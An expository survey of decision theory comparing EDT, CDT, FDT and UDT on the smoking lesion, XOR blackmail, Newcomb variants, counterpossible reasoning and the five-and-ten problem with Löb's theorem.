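These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, and Gibbard and Harper saw that the probabilities can be the same too. Yudkowsky and Soares convert one problem into the other by changing the labels. The agent's predisposition becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes the cancer, and an empty box becomes death. In the resulting model, smokers always have the lesion and non-smokers never do. An EDT agent therefore assigns an expected value of $990,000 to refraining and $11,000 to smoking, so she refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking is worth an extra $1,000 whether or not she will get cancer.

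Most people side with CDT here. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, calls the problem relatively uncontroversial and treats it as an ordinary example of confounding in statistics. He writes one equation for whether someone smokes and another for whether she gets cancer, and each depends on the lesion and other influences. To find the effect of smoking, he uses Pearl's interventions, setting smoking to "yes" or "no" for everybody. If smoking is harmless, the cancer rate is the same in both cases. Comparing people who smoke with those who don't gives a different answer, because the two groups differ in how many have the lesion.

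In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) imagines a healthy non-smoker asking a smoker with cancer, "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?" The smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. Rachel defended taking the extra $1,000 in much the same way. If the smoker's answer is good, Rachel's seems good too. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either two-boxing and smoking or one-boxing and refraining.

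FDT agents one-box and smoke, so their defenders have to explain how the two problems differ. In a test Yudkowsky gave in 2010, a CDT agent can make two precommitments. One binds her to take one box and takes effect before the prediction. The other binds her not to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would eagerly make the first, because it would make the predictor much more likely to fill the box. She would refuse the second, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving her chance of survival.

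The test is persuasive because it relies only on CDT's own standards. It shows that the predictor responds to how the agent will decide, while the lesion doesn't. But a causal decision theorist can accept this difference and say it no longer matters once the predictor has made its forecast. After the forecast, a CDT agent would refuse both precommitments.

### Why an FDT agent smokes

An FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction, but her graph for the smoking lesion has no arrow from that function to the lesion or the cancer.

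The graph also has to show how the lesion influences smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares assume it does this by changing what people want. Someone with the lesion values smoking at $1,000, and someone without it values smoking at −$1. FDT can return different outputs for these two sets of preferences, so the graph needs two variables, *L* for FDT's output for people with the lesion and *N* for its output for people without it. The lesion determines which of these outputs a person acts on.

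Suppose that the agent in fact has the lesion, though she can't tell. She gives having it a probability of *p*, and gives *N* being "smoke" a probability of *q*. She compares two suppositions:

- *L* is "smoke": *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
- *L* is "refrain": *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

The $10,000 comes from the 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 from the 99% chance of surviving without it. Neither figure changes with *L*. Smoking is therefore better by *p* × $1,000, the value of smoking multiplied by the probability that *L* is the output controlling what she does. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion, the advantage is $200.

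This calculation requires the agent to use her preferences without knowing what they are. Eells objected in 1984 that this was unrealistic, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They add that the problem is unfair to EDT because it gives the EDT agent false beliefs. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be evidence of the lesion. For the correlation to exist, the people around her must decide in some other way, and she must not know this. (A population of FDT agents would produce the correlation, since the people with the lesion would smoke and the others wouldn't.)

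Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. This is a large concession, because it is also their standard example of a problem in which FDT does better than EDT.

### The tickle defence

EDT has an answer to the smoking lesion that doesn't require changing the theory. Eells pointed out that a smoker can usually tell that she wants to smoke. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them this desire, she receives the bad news when she notices the desire, and going on to smoke tells her nothing more:

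P(lesion | smoke, desire) = P(lesion | desire).

Her chance of survival is then the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT recommends smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire she feels.

The defence is a problem for anyone who likes EDT for recommending one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT that smokes for this reason also takes both of Newcomb's boxes. If the agent can notice the inclination that the predictor relied on, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. An evidential decision theorist who wants to both smoke and one-box has to argue that introspection reveals the effects of the lesion but not the basis of the prediction.

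Neal doubts that the tickle defence explains why nearly everyone thinks one should smoke in the smoking lesion problem. He suspects that people reach this answer by thinking about causes, and that the defence is a later attempt to remove causes from the reasoning. He also cites Ahmed's remark that someone who can feel the tickle isn't facing a real smoking lesion problem, since EDT and CDT then give her the same advice.

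The defence works only if the lesion acts through beliefs or desires that the agent can notice. Neal therefore imagines a world in which everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts about the lesion. The lesion affects which decision rule people use, and those who have it tend to use CDT. There is no special desire to notice, so the choice itself is the first sign of the lesion. EDT then seems to recommend refraining, while CDT still recommends smoking.

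Eells and Ahmed had both considered and rejected this possibility. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and EDT and CDT agree about what those people should do. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. Eells argued that a common cause can't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that people can try to be rational and still get decision theory wrong, as 57 years of disagreement about Newcomb's problem show.

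Neal thinks one should smoke in this case too. Suppose you noticed that people who make what you consider rational decisions get cancer more often than others. Would you try to avoid cancer by making decisions you consider irrational?

### Lesions that interfere with FDT

Levinstein and Soares discuss a similar lesion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, using a case of Joyce's called Murder Lesion. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. 20% of the population has a lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Among people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Among people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

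Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooting has an expected value of about −16.7 for an EDT agent, who therefore doesn't shoot. Levinstein and Soares say that a model of an FDT agent's choice shouldn't include an arrow from the lesion to her decision function. FDT's output for a given set of beliefs and goals is a mathematical fact, so a lesion can't change it, though it can change whether someone acts on it.

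The paper works through one way of filling in the details. Some people automatically shoot and others automatically don't, and the lesion affects how many people are of each kind. Everyone else does what FDT recommends, and a fifth of them have the lesion, as in the population as a whole. Shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 for them, so FDT recommends it.

Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may end up worse off on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Causal decision theorists give the same explanation for why two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers. Levinstein and Soares can accept this explanation for shooters and reject it for two-boxers only if the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's decision function and the lesion doesn't.

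It isn't always obvious which facts depend on the decision function. In a case devised by Andy Egan in 2007, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but you don't want to die, and you are confident that only a psychopath would press the button. If psychopathy is a condition like the lesion, and you initially think you probably don't have it, FDT may recommend pressing. Levinstein and Soares prefer to treat being a psychopath as partly a matter of what one would do in various circumstances. Psychopathy then depends on the decision function, and FDT recommends not pressing. They acknowledge that one could also model the case like Murder Lesion, so an FDT agent has to decide what psychopathy is before she can draw her graph.

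### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares offer two other problems to show what is wrong with EDT. Neither requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires. In the cosmic ray problem, she can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

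Suppose an EDT agent is almost certain that she is someone who takes the $1. If she learned that she had taken the $100, the best explanation would be a cosmic ray. She would expect to gain $100 and pay $1,000, a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1. Her belief about herself is correct, and on the rare occasions when she does take the $100, a cosmic ray is responsible.

CDT and FDT agents take the $100. Whether a cosmic ray strikes doesn't depend on their act or on their decision function, so they ignore the correlation. If someone told them that they only took the $100 when a ray hit them, they would take it anyway, making the claim false.

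This happens only if the EDT agent is almost certain that she isn't inclined to take the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she takes the $1 only if her prior probability of being so inclined is below about nine in a million. An EDT agent who expects to take the $100 will take it, and her expectation will be correct. A defender of EDT can therefore blame the strange prior for the bad choice. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a decision theory shouldn't let an agent's expectation that she will choose badly become her reason for doing so.

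### XOR blackmail

In Yudkowsky and Soares's other problem, EDT goes wrong without an unusual prior. "XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of these two". An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is never wrong and is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of the following holds:

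- she has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter
- she has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter

The letter explains this rule. The results are as follows.

| Her policy | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

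Once the letter has arrived, an EDT agent pays. She reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, but if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000.

Paying does not affect whether she has termites. If *t* is the prior probability that she has them, a policy of refusing costs *t* × $1,000,000 on average. A policy of paying costs the same amount plus (1 − *t*) × $1,000, because she also loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound. With a 1% chance of termites, the policy of paying costs her an extra $990 on average. The predictor can repeatedly take money from EDT agents by sending them this apparently good news.

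The tickle defence doesn't help, because once the agent has the letter, the rule for sending it connects her act to the termites even if she knows her desires perfectly. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, because an agent who is nearly certain that she will pay still thinks that refusing would mean termites. For these reasons, Levinstein and Soares use XOR blackmail instead of the smoking lesion in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

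CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they imagine different things when they consider paying. If an agent with termites has received the letter and follows CDT, she imagines paying the $1,000 and still having termites, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. If she follows FDT, she imagines that the letter would not have come. Paying affects whether the letter is sent, but not whether she has termites.

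The argument from riches again depends on whom one compares. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, so an evidential decision theorist could argue that paying makes people richer. The argument favors refusing only if one also counts the people who never received a letter. Defenders of FDT count such people in every problem, but a causal decision theorist doesn't need to, because she refuses on the grounds that paying can't remove termites.

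An evidential reasoner also refuses to pay if she chooses a policy before taking the letter into account, as UDT recommends. Under her prior, her policy is uncorrelated with whether her house has termites, so the chance of termites is *t* under either policy, and the policy of paying costs more. EDT goes wrong in XOR blackmail because it conditions on the letter before comparing the options.

Choosing a policy doesn't solve the smoking lesion problem the way it solves XOR blackmail. In XOR blackmail, the letter is an effect of both the termites and the agent's policy, which correlate only among people who receive it. The lesion is a common cause, so it correlates with smoking across the whole population, before anyone makes an observation. If a person's policy is itself evidence of the lesion, an evidential reasoner who compares policies will still refrain. To justify smoking, she needs the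 tickle defence or an argument that nobody who reasons as she does would find such a correlation. XOR blackmail is a cleaner problem, but it doesn't settle how an evidential reasoner should handle the smoking lesion.

### A predictor who knows only that you are Scottish

FDT's answers to these problems assume that predictions depend on the agent's decision function and that lesions don't. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most predictors make predictions that don't depend on it either.

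Suppose Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. A predictor could then forecast your choice from your nationality alone. Or it might look at your past choices, or paint the open box green because it knows you find green things hard to resist. None of these methods runs your algorithm or anything like it. Yet a predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for EDT and CDT to disagree.

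If FDT treats such forecasts as mere correlations, it will recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for accepting FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing didn't depend on how the predictor worked.

The case distinguishes FDT from EDT only if you don't know what the predictor used or don't know which group you belong to. If you know that you are Scottish and that the predictor looks only at nationality, you know that the closed box is full, and both theories recommend taking both boxes.

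Some defenders of FDT accept two-boxing here. One commenter on MacAskill's critique says that nationality determines what is in the box, so there is no point in leaving the $1,000 behind. Demski distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the choice is evidence about the box, from functional ones, in which the contents depend on the decision function. The transparent-box problem is functional but not evidential, so he expects some problems to be the reverse. Neal, who defends CDT, recommends two-boxing if the predictor uses statistics about categories of people, and one-boxing if it simulates their thoughts.

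This reply is consistent with what Levinstein and Soares say about the predictor who looks at eye colour, but it weakens the argument from riches. If people don't know how the predictor works, one-boxers will still be richer on average than two-boxers. A defender of FDT has to say that these one-boxers are rich because of their nationality and that the two-boxers chose correctly, which is the same kind of explanation a causal decision theorist gives for every predictor.

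### Dependence by degrees

Demski also suggests that the Scottish predictor's forecast may depend partly on your decision function. Suppose you are Scottish and take both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If your reasoning led to one-boxing instead, theirs might too. This would change how Scots behave as a group, though perhaps not enough to change the forecast.

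Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem can be used to put numbers on this suggestion. The predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, filling every closed box if most people would take one box and leaving them all empty otherwise. Suppose participants know only that one-boxers make up either 60% or 40% of the population. A participant who thinks these equally likely and considers herself typical should be 60% confident that the box is full if she takes one box and 40% confident if she takes both. EDT then values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. Neal thinks she should take both boxes, since one person's choice can't affect what is in them.

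FDT's advice depends on how many people share an agent's decision function. If a fifth of the population follows FDT and the rest divide evenly, FDT's output determines whether 60% or 40% of people take one box. That determines whether the boxes are full, so an FDT agent takes one box. If only 1% of people follow FDT and their choices can't change which group is the majority, the agent takes both.

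Shared functions can also connect an agent to people who aren't predicting what the agent will do. Schwarz imagines someone who is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", the son might well never have existed, so FDT tells him to have them. The father's choice depends on the same function as the son's, even though the father is neither a predictor nor a lesion.

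Schwarz thinks this result counts against FDT, because people who follow FDT in this situation have much worse lives than people who follow CDT. The result also shows that an agent who follows FDT considers what would happen if FDT gave a different answer to everyone who has ever used it in the same situation, and not just what sort of person it would be good for her to be.

### From a lesion to a predictor in small steps

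MacAskill next objects that there is no sharp line between lesions and predictors. In his example, a physical condition makes people tend to take one box and also, through a process that involves no prediction, causes money to be in the closed box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it recommends smoking. MacAskill then changes the example so that the condition affects the box through another person, who examines you, sees that the condition will make you take one box, and puts the money in. He expects defenders of FDT to recommend taking one box in this case.

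There are many cases in between. The person filling the box might understand only part of what she is doing, or none of it. One could also make the physical condition gradually more complicated until it resembled a mind making predictions. At some point in the series, FDT's advice would have to change from taking both boxes to taking one. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny physical difference could change what it is rational to do.

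A commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that adding a person to the process need not change FDT's advice. Someone who checks for a physical condition and fills the box accordingly may be doing only what the blind process did. In the simplest graph of the case, the condition influences the decision but doesn't depend on it, so the agent should still take both boxes. This reply answers the first example but not the gradual series, which ends with a real predictor.

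Demski replies that every theory of expected utility produces sudden changes in advice. If one act is worth 1 and another is worth 0.999, a very small change can make the second act better. Demski compares this to choosing between two hotels as the price of the more expensive one slowly falls.

These comparisons help only if the expected values change gradually. At the point where a traveller switches hotels, the two are almost equally good for her, so her choice hardly matters. But if a prediction either depends on the agent's decision function or doesn't, then at some point in MacAskill's series one-boxing goes from being $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better.

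An agent can avoid this jump if she is unsure whether the prediction depends on her function. Let *w* be her probability that it does. One-boxing is then better by *w* × $979,000 − (1 − *w*) × $1,000, which is positive if *w* is above about 0.1%. As the process becomes more like a predictor, *w* can rise gradually, and her choice changes at the point where the two options are equally good. An FDT agent would therefore take one box unless she was almost certain that the prediction did not depend on her function.

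Letting dependence come in degrees would also avoid the jump. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, so that a decent but imperfect model of an agent still varies with her output. They admit that nobody has a full theory of this.

### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

An agent can be uncertain about whether a predictor computes her function only if there is a fact about whether it does. MacAskill doubts that there is one. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Given 6288 + 1048, ours displays 7336 and the foreign one −7336.

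If the minus sign means the same abroad as it does here, the foreign machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result, so the two machines run different algorithms. But if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that the right description depends on how people interpret the display, and that no further physical fact settles it. If so, whether a predictor has run your algorithm also depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and FDT doesn't give definite advice even when the predictor simulates you.

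One commenter answers that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other. If your simulation outputs "deux boîtes" when you output "two boxes", the different words don't matter. This seems right about the calculators, because subjunctive dependence requires only that both displays would differ if the sum were different, and they would on either reading of the minus sign.

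But MacAskill has a harder version of the objection. On most accounts of physical computation, a system can compute many things at once, because its physical states can be matched to the steps of a computation in many ways. Some process in the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm under one of these mappings. An FDT agent who supposed that her function had a different output would then also have to suppose that the economy was different, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice. Appealing to isomorphism makes this problem worse, since it makes matches easier to find. Demski agrees that a successful account must exclude such matches, and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

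He argues that other theories need some of the same facts. If what someone feels depends on which computation her brain is running, as many philosophers of mind believe, there must be a fact about which computation that is. A Bayesian's probabilities are already partly subjective, and an agent's view of what depends on her function might be too. CDT also assumes that the agent starts with a correct graph, as Yudkowsky pointed out when he presented TDT.

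Demski originally went further, arguing that because physics is mathematics, causal decision theorists must also reason about mathematical falsehoods. Another commenter objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would follow if its state suddenly changed, without supposing that any of the mathematics is false. Demski then withdrew the argument.

Another advantage of CDT is that experiments can test causal graphs. In one of Neal's smoking stories, researchers randomly assign people to smoke or not and find no difference in their cancer rates, which is good evidence that smoking is harmless. There is no matching experiment for subjunctive dependence. Researchers could force randomly chosen people to take one box, but this would change what they did without changing what their decision functions returned.

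## Reasoning about outputs the function does not give

What a decision function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so no experiment could make it return something different. Suppose Fiona's function returns "one box" when she gives it her beliefs and goals in Newcomb's problem. It is then as impossible for the function to return "two boxes" for that input as it is for 6288 and 1048 to add up to 3159. But to compare her options using FDT, Fiona has to ask what would happen if the function did return "two boxes".

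Philosophers call a conditional a counterpossible if its "if" clause is logically or mathematically impossible. Standard accounts of counterfactuals don't help us evaluate these. They count "if A were true, B would be true" as true when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true whatever B is. So "if my function returned 'two boxes', the closed box would be empty" and "if my function returned 'two boxes', the closed box would be full" both count as true.

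Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though for all they know its falsehood is impossible. An FDT agent also has a narrower task, since she only needs to know how things like a predictor's forecast would change, and people seem to manage this fairly well.

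The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because they don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, while Fiona already expects to take one box. Asking what would happen if she took two is more like asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. People can discuss such questions, but that doesn't show what rules they are following.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that causal decision theorists have a similar problem in a deterministic world, where an agent can perform only one act. If an FDT agent can't "control" what her function returns, a CDT agent can't "control" what her body does either. A causal decision theorist can reply that a different act would require a different past or a breach of physical law, both of which are at least logically possible, unlike a different output from the same function.

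### Imagining a different function

An agent could use a different decision function, so perhaps she should ask what would happen if she did. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant like this, called FDT′. The agent goes through a list of other functions, works out how well she would do if she ran each one instead of her actual function *d*, and acts as the best of them would.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice using a model of *d*. If she imagines running a one-boxing function instead while the predictor still models *d*, the forecast stays the same and one-boxing costs her $1,000. To get FDT's answer, she must imagine that everyone who predicts *d* makes the forecast that would be right for the other function. This means imagining that *d* behaves in a way it doesn't, which is again a mathematical falsehood.

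Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is a contingent claim, because there could be such agents. If Fiona had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have studied that agent and made a different forecast. Schwarz thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent is certain she follows FDT and holds this fixed in everything she imagines, but they don't explain why she should.

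### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

If the supposition does have to be impossible, the agent needs a way to limit what she infers from it. Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, derive a contradiction, and conclude that there isn't one. Schwarz points out that in these arguments they accept whatever follows from the supposition, including contradictions.

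An agent who reasoned like this about her own function could prove anything, by what logicians call the principle of explosion. Suppose *F* returns "two boxes", although arithmetic implies that it doesn't. Then either *F* returns "two boxes" or the closed box holds a million dollars. But *F* doesn't return "two boxes", so the closed box holds a million dollars. The same reasoning would show that the box is empty or, in Schwarz's example, that it contains a round square.

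The agent might avoid explosion by refusing to draw some of these conclusions, but then her probabilities become incoherent. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, since she could hardly calculate anything if she doubted that 0 and 1 are different numbers. She is also certain, for the sake of the supposition, that *F* returns "two boxes". But the axioms imply that *F* returns "one box", and the laws of probability require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties. She must therefore either give two incompatible outputs a probability of 1 each or violate that requirement.

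Schwarz also asks what else stays the same when an agent supposes that FDT returns an output it does not in fact return. Say FDT returns B for one problem and B′ for another. If the agent supposes that it returns A for the first problem, should she still assume that it returns B′ for the second? If not, she might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

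Yudkowsky and Soares's examples seem to differ on whether changing FDT's output for one input also changes its output for others. In their graph of the transparent boxes problem, FDT's output on seeing a full box and its output on seeing an empty one are separate variables, and the agent can change one without changing the other. In another example, an agent values being fit at $1,000,000 and skipping each gym visit at $1,000. A CDT agent never goes, because going today neither guarantees nor is necessary for going later. An FDT agent goes, because she assumes that if she goes today she will keep going. Next week's decision has at least slightly different inputs, so here the outputs for different inputs have to change together. The theory doesn't specify how similar two inputs must be for this to happen.

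### Joyce's representation theorem

Decision theorists also defend expected utility with representation theorems. These show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utilities. One typical condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Such a theorem justifies the formula without relying on intuitions about particular cases.

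Joyce's 1999 theorem covers both EDT and CDT. It leaves open how an agent should revise her beliefs when she supposes that she performs an act, and the two theories give different accounts of this. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT gives a third account, and that the theorem therefore applies to it too.

Schwarz doubts this because the theorem restricts how an agent may revise her beliefs. Her revised probabilities must be coherent, and FDT's may not be. When she supposes an act, she must also be certain that she performs it. FDT clearly violates this condition in some cases. In the transparent-box problem, an FDT agent considers taking both boxes on seeing that the second is full. When she supposes that her function gives this output, she thinks there is only a 1% chance that she will see a full box. She is therefore 99% sure that she won't perform the act she is evaluating.

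A defender of FDT could apply the theorem to outputs instead of acts. The agent is certain of the output she supposes, so this would remove the second conflict, but it wouldn't make her probabilities coherent. The defender would also have to explain why a ranking of outputs should determine how the agent acts. FDT could still be right, but its defenders need to prove a representation theorem of their own or show in detail how to adapt Joyce's.

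### Kocurek's two readings of "my decision function"

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek argues that FDT rarely needs counterpossibles, and that the problem they pose is solvable when it does. He defends CDT himself, but accepts FDT's answers to the standard cases for the sake of argument.

His first argument depends on an ambiguity that the phrase "the number of planets" illustrates. The phrase can mean whichever number there happened to be (the *de dicto* reading) or the particular number there actually is, which is eight (the *de re* reading). The number of planets could have been odd on the first reading, because there could have been nine planets, but not on the second, because eight could not have been odd.

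"Fiona's decision function" has the same two readings. The *de re* reading refers to the particular function she actually uses, which could not have returned anything else. The *de dicto* reading refers to whichever function she uses in the imagined situation. "Fiona's decision function returns 'two boxes'" could then have been true, because she could have used a different function. Schwarz suggested something close to this.

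Kocurek thinks the *de dicto* reading suits most people better, since they don't know which function describes their reasoning and their calculations should reflect this uncertainty. The two readings are equivalent only under some modest assumptions and a strong one he calls Counterfactual Robustness. This requires the agent to be certain that she would still be using the same function if its output had been different. A person might satisfy it after years of therapy or repeated brain scans, or by becoming so convinced of a decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. The assumption is more plausible for artificial agents that can read their own source code, which were the original motivation for FDT.

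According to Kocurek, the *de dicto* reading still tells an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, smoke in the smoking lesion problem and stay in Damascus. He doesn't discuss the psychological twin, where the choice of reading could matter. Suppose Fiona plays the twin game against an alien who arrived at FDT independently. If she had used a different function, the alien would still have used FDT. On the *de dicto* reading, therefore, the alien would do the same thing whether or not she defected, so she should defect. Yudkowsky and Soares want her to cooperate, because one function determines both choices.

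The same feature would help FDT with Schwarz's example of a man deciding whether to have children. His father would have followed FDT whatever kind of agent the son was, so the son could remain childless without imagining that he was never born. Defenders of FDT who adopt the *de dicto* reading avoid this problem but lose some of the cooperation that made the theory attractive.

For agents who do know their own function, Kocurek answers Schwarz's worry about incoherent probabilities by distinguishing two meanings of words like "not" and "and". A theorist describing an agent uses these words in the classical way, but the agent might use them differently. For example, a logician who denies that every statement is either true or false needn't be certain of "A or not-A" in her own sense of "not", but the theorist can still describe her probabilities with a classical "not" that obeys the usual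 laws.

The same treatment works for an agent who supposes a contradiction. She may give "A and not-A" a probability of 1 in her own language, while the theorist's classical version of the sentence keeps a probability of 0. The laws of probability, which the theorist states in classical terms, still hold. On this view, to suppose something impossible is to reinterpret some of one's own words. The agent looks for a possible world and an interpretation of her words that together make the "if" clause true, then checks whether they also make the rest of the conditional true.

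This shows how the revised probabilities could be coherent, but it doesn't determine what they should be. On some interpretations, "my function returns 'two boxes'" is true and so is "the predictor forecast two boxes". On others, only the statement about the function changes. FDT needs the first kind of interpretation for predictors and the second kind for lesions. Kocurek acknowledges that there are vastly many interpretations and that context determines which are reasonable. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which dependences to assume by finding out which earn the most utility in typical situations, although he would prefer an account of how an agent ought to judge them. He concludes that the problem is solvable but that the best solution remains open.

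### Deriving the consequences by proof

One alternative is to have the agent prove what follows from each of her options. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version of UDT that does this. The environment is a program *E*, which contains the agent's program *A* and computes the outcome. The agent has a finite list of policies and a list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and proceeds as follows:

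1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. For each policy, look for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that if *A* returns this policy then *E* returns this outcome.
3. If there is such a proof, adopt the policy.
4. Otherwise, move to the next outcome and repeat. If no outcome yields a proof, adopt the first policy on the list.

This doesn't require a graph or a separate method for finding copies of the agent. If a predictor's program contains a copy, even a heavily disguised one, the proof has to account for it.

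Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The best outcome is $1,001,000. If there were a proof that two-boxing leads to it, the agent would take both boxes and get only $1,000, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof, and by the same reasoning there is none for one-boxing. The next-best outcome is $1,000,000. The agent can prove that one-boxing leads to this outcome, because the predictor's model of *A* returns the same output as *A*, so the agent takes one box.

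Soares and Fallenstein don't consider this a satisfactory formalisation. To find out whether each proof exists, the agent would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. They can accept this because they are defining the best policy, not designing a practical program. But the method also fails if the agent can't prove what a good policy would lead to, as may happen when the environment is random or contains other agents searching for proofs about this one.

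The principle of explosion, by which a false "if" clause implies anything, also causes trouble. Suppose one uses the method to evaluate a simple program that always returns "low", when "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. One can easily prove that the program doesn't return "medium", and it follows that if it returns "medium", it earns 3. The method may then recommend "medium" as the best policy.

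### Taking $5 instead of $10

A false "if" clause can also mislead an agent about its own options. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the five-and-ten problem to show how. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the rules of the game, and it follows this procedure:

- Search for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*".
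- If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though this procedure looks sensible. The explanation uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument goes like this:

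1. Suppose P is provable. Then a long enough search will find a proof.
2. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the part of P about taking the $5 is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. The agent can check all this reasoning from its own source code, so it can prove the statement in step 5.
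7. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

This proof is valid, and P is true. But in logic, "if I take the $10, I get $0" means only that the agent doesn't both take the $10 and get something other than $0, so refusing the $10 is enough to make it true. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't help the agent, because its bad choice keeps the statement true.

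*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a post by Vladimir Slepnev, describes a version of the problem with a malicious adviser. The agent checks any proof it receives and acts on it if it is valid. The adviser can supply a valid proof that a bad act is best, and the agent makes the conclusion true by acting on it. The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT.

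A real agent can search only through proofs up to some length, so the argument needs a bounded version of Löb's theorem. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists as an open problem how much longer the resulting proof might have to be. Until someone answers this, it is hard to say how much an agent could search before spurious proofs became a danger.

FDT avoids the five-and-ten problem if someone gives the agent a correct graph. She sets *F* to "take the $10" and follows the arrow to a payoff of $10. The problem arises when the agent has to work out from logic alone what payoff would follow from each output.

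### Repairs

The procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe also takes the $10, because it looks first for a proof that some act leads to the best outcome. A proof that taking the $5 leads to $10 would make the agent take the $5 and get $5, so a sound system can't contain one. The agent can prove that taking the $10 leads to $10 directly from the rules of the game. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* favours a similar repair, in which the agent scores each act by the highest payoff it can prove the act would guarantee.

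An agent that takes whichever act looks better in the first proof it finds can still choose wrongly. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the $10 in the simple game, because the genuine proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant note that in an equivalent game that is harder to predict, the genuine proof is longer while the spurious one is hardly any longer, so the shortest proof may be spurious.

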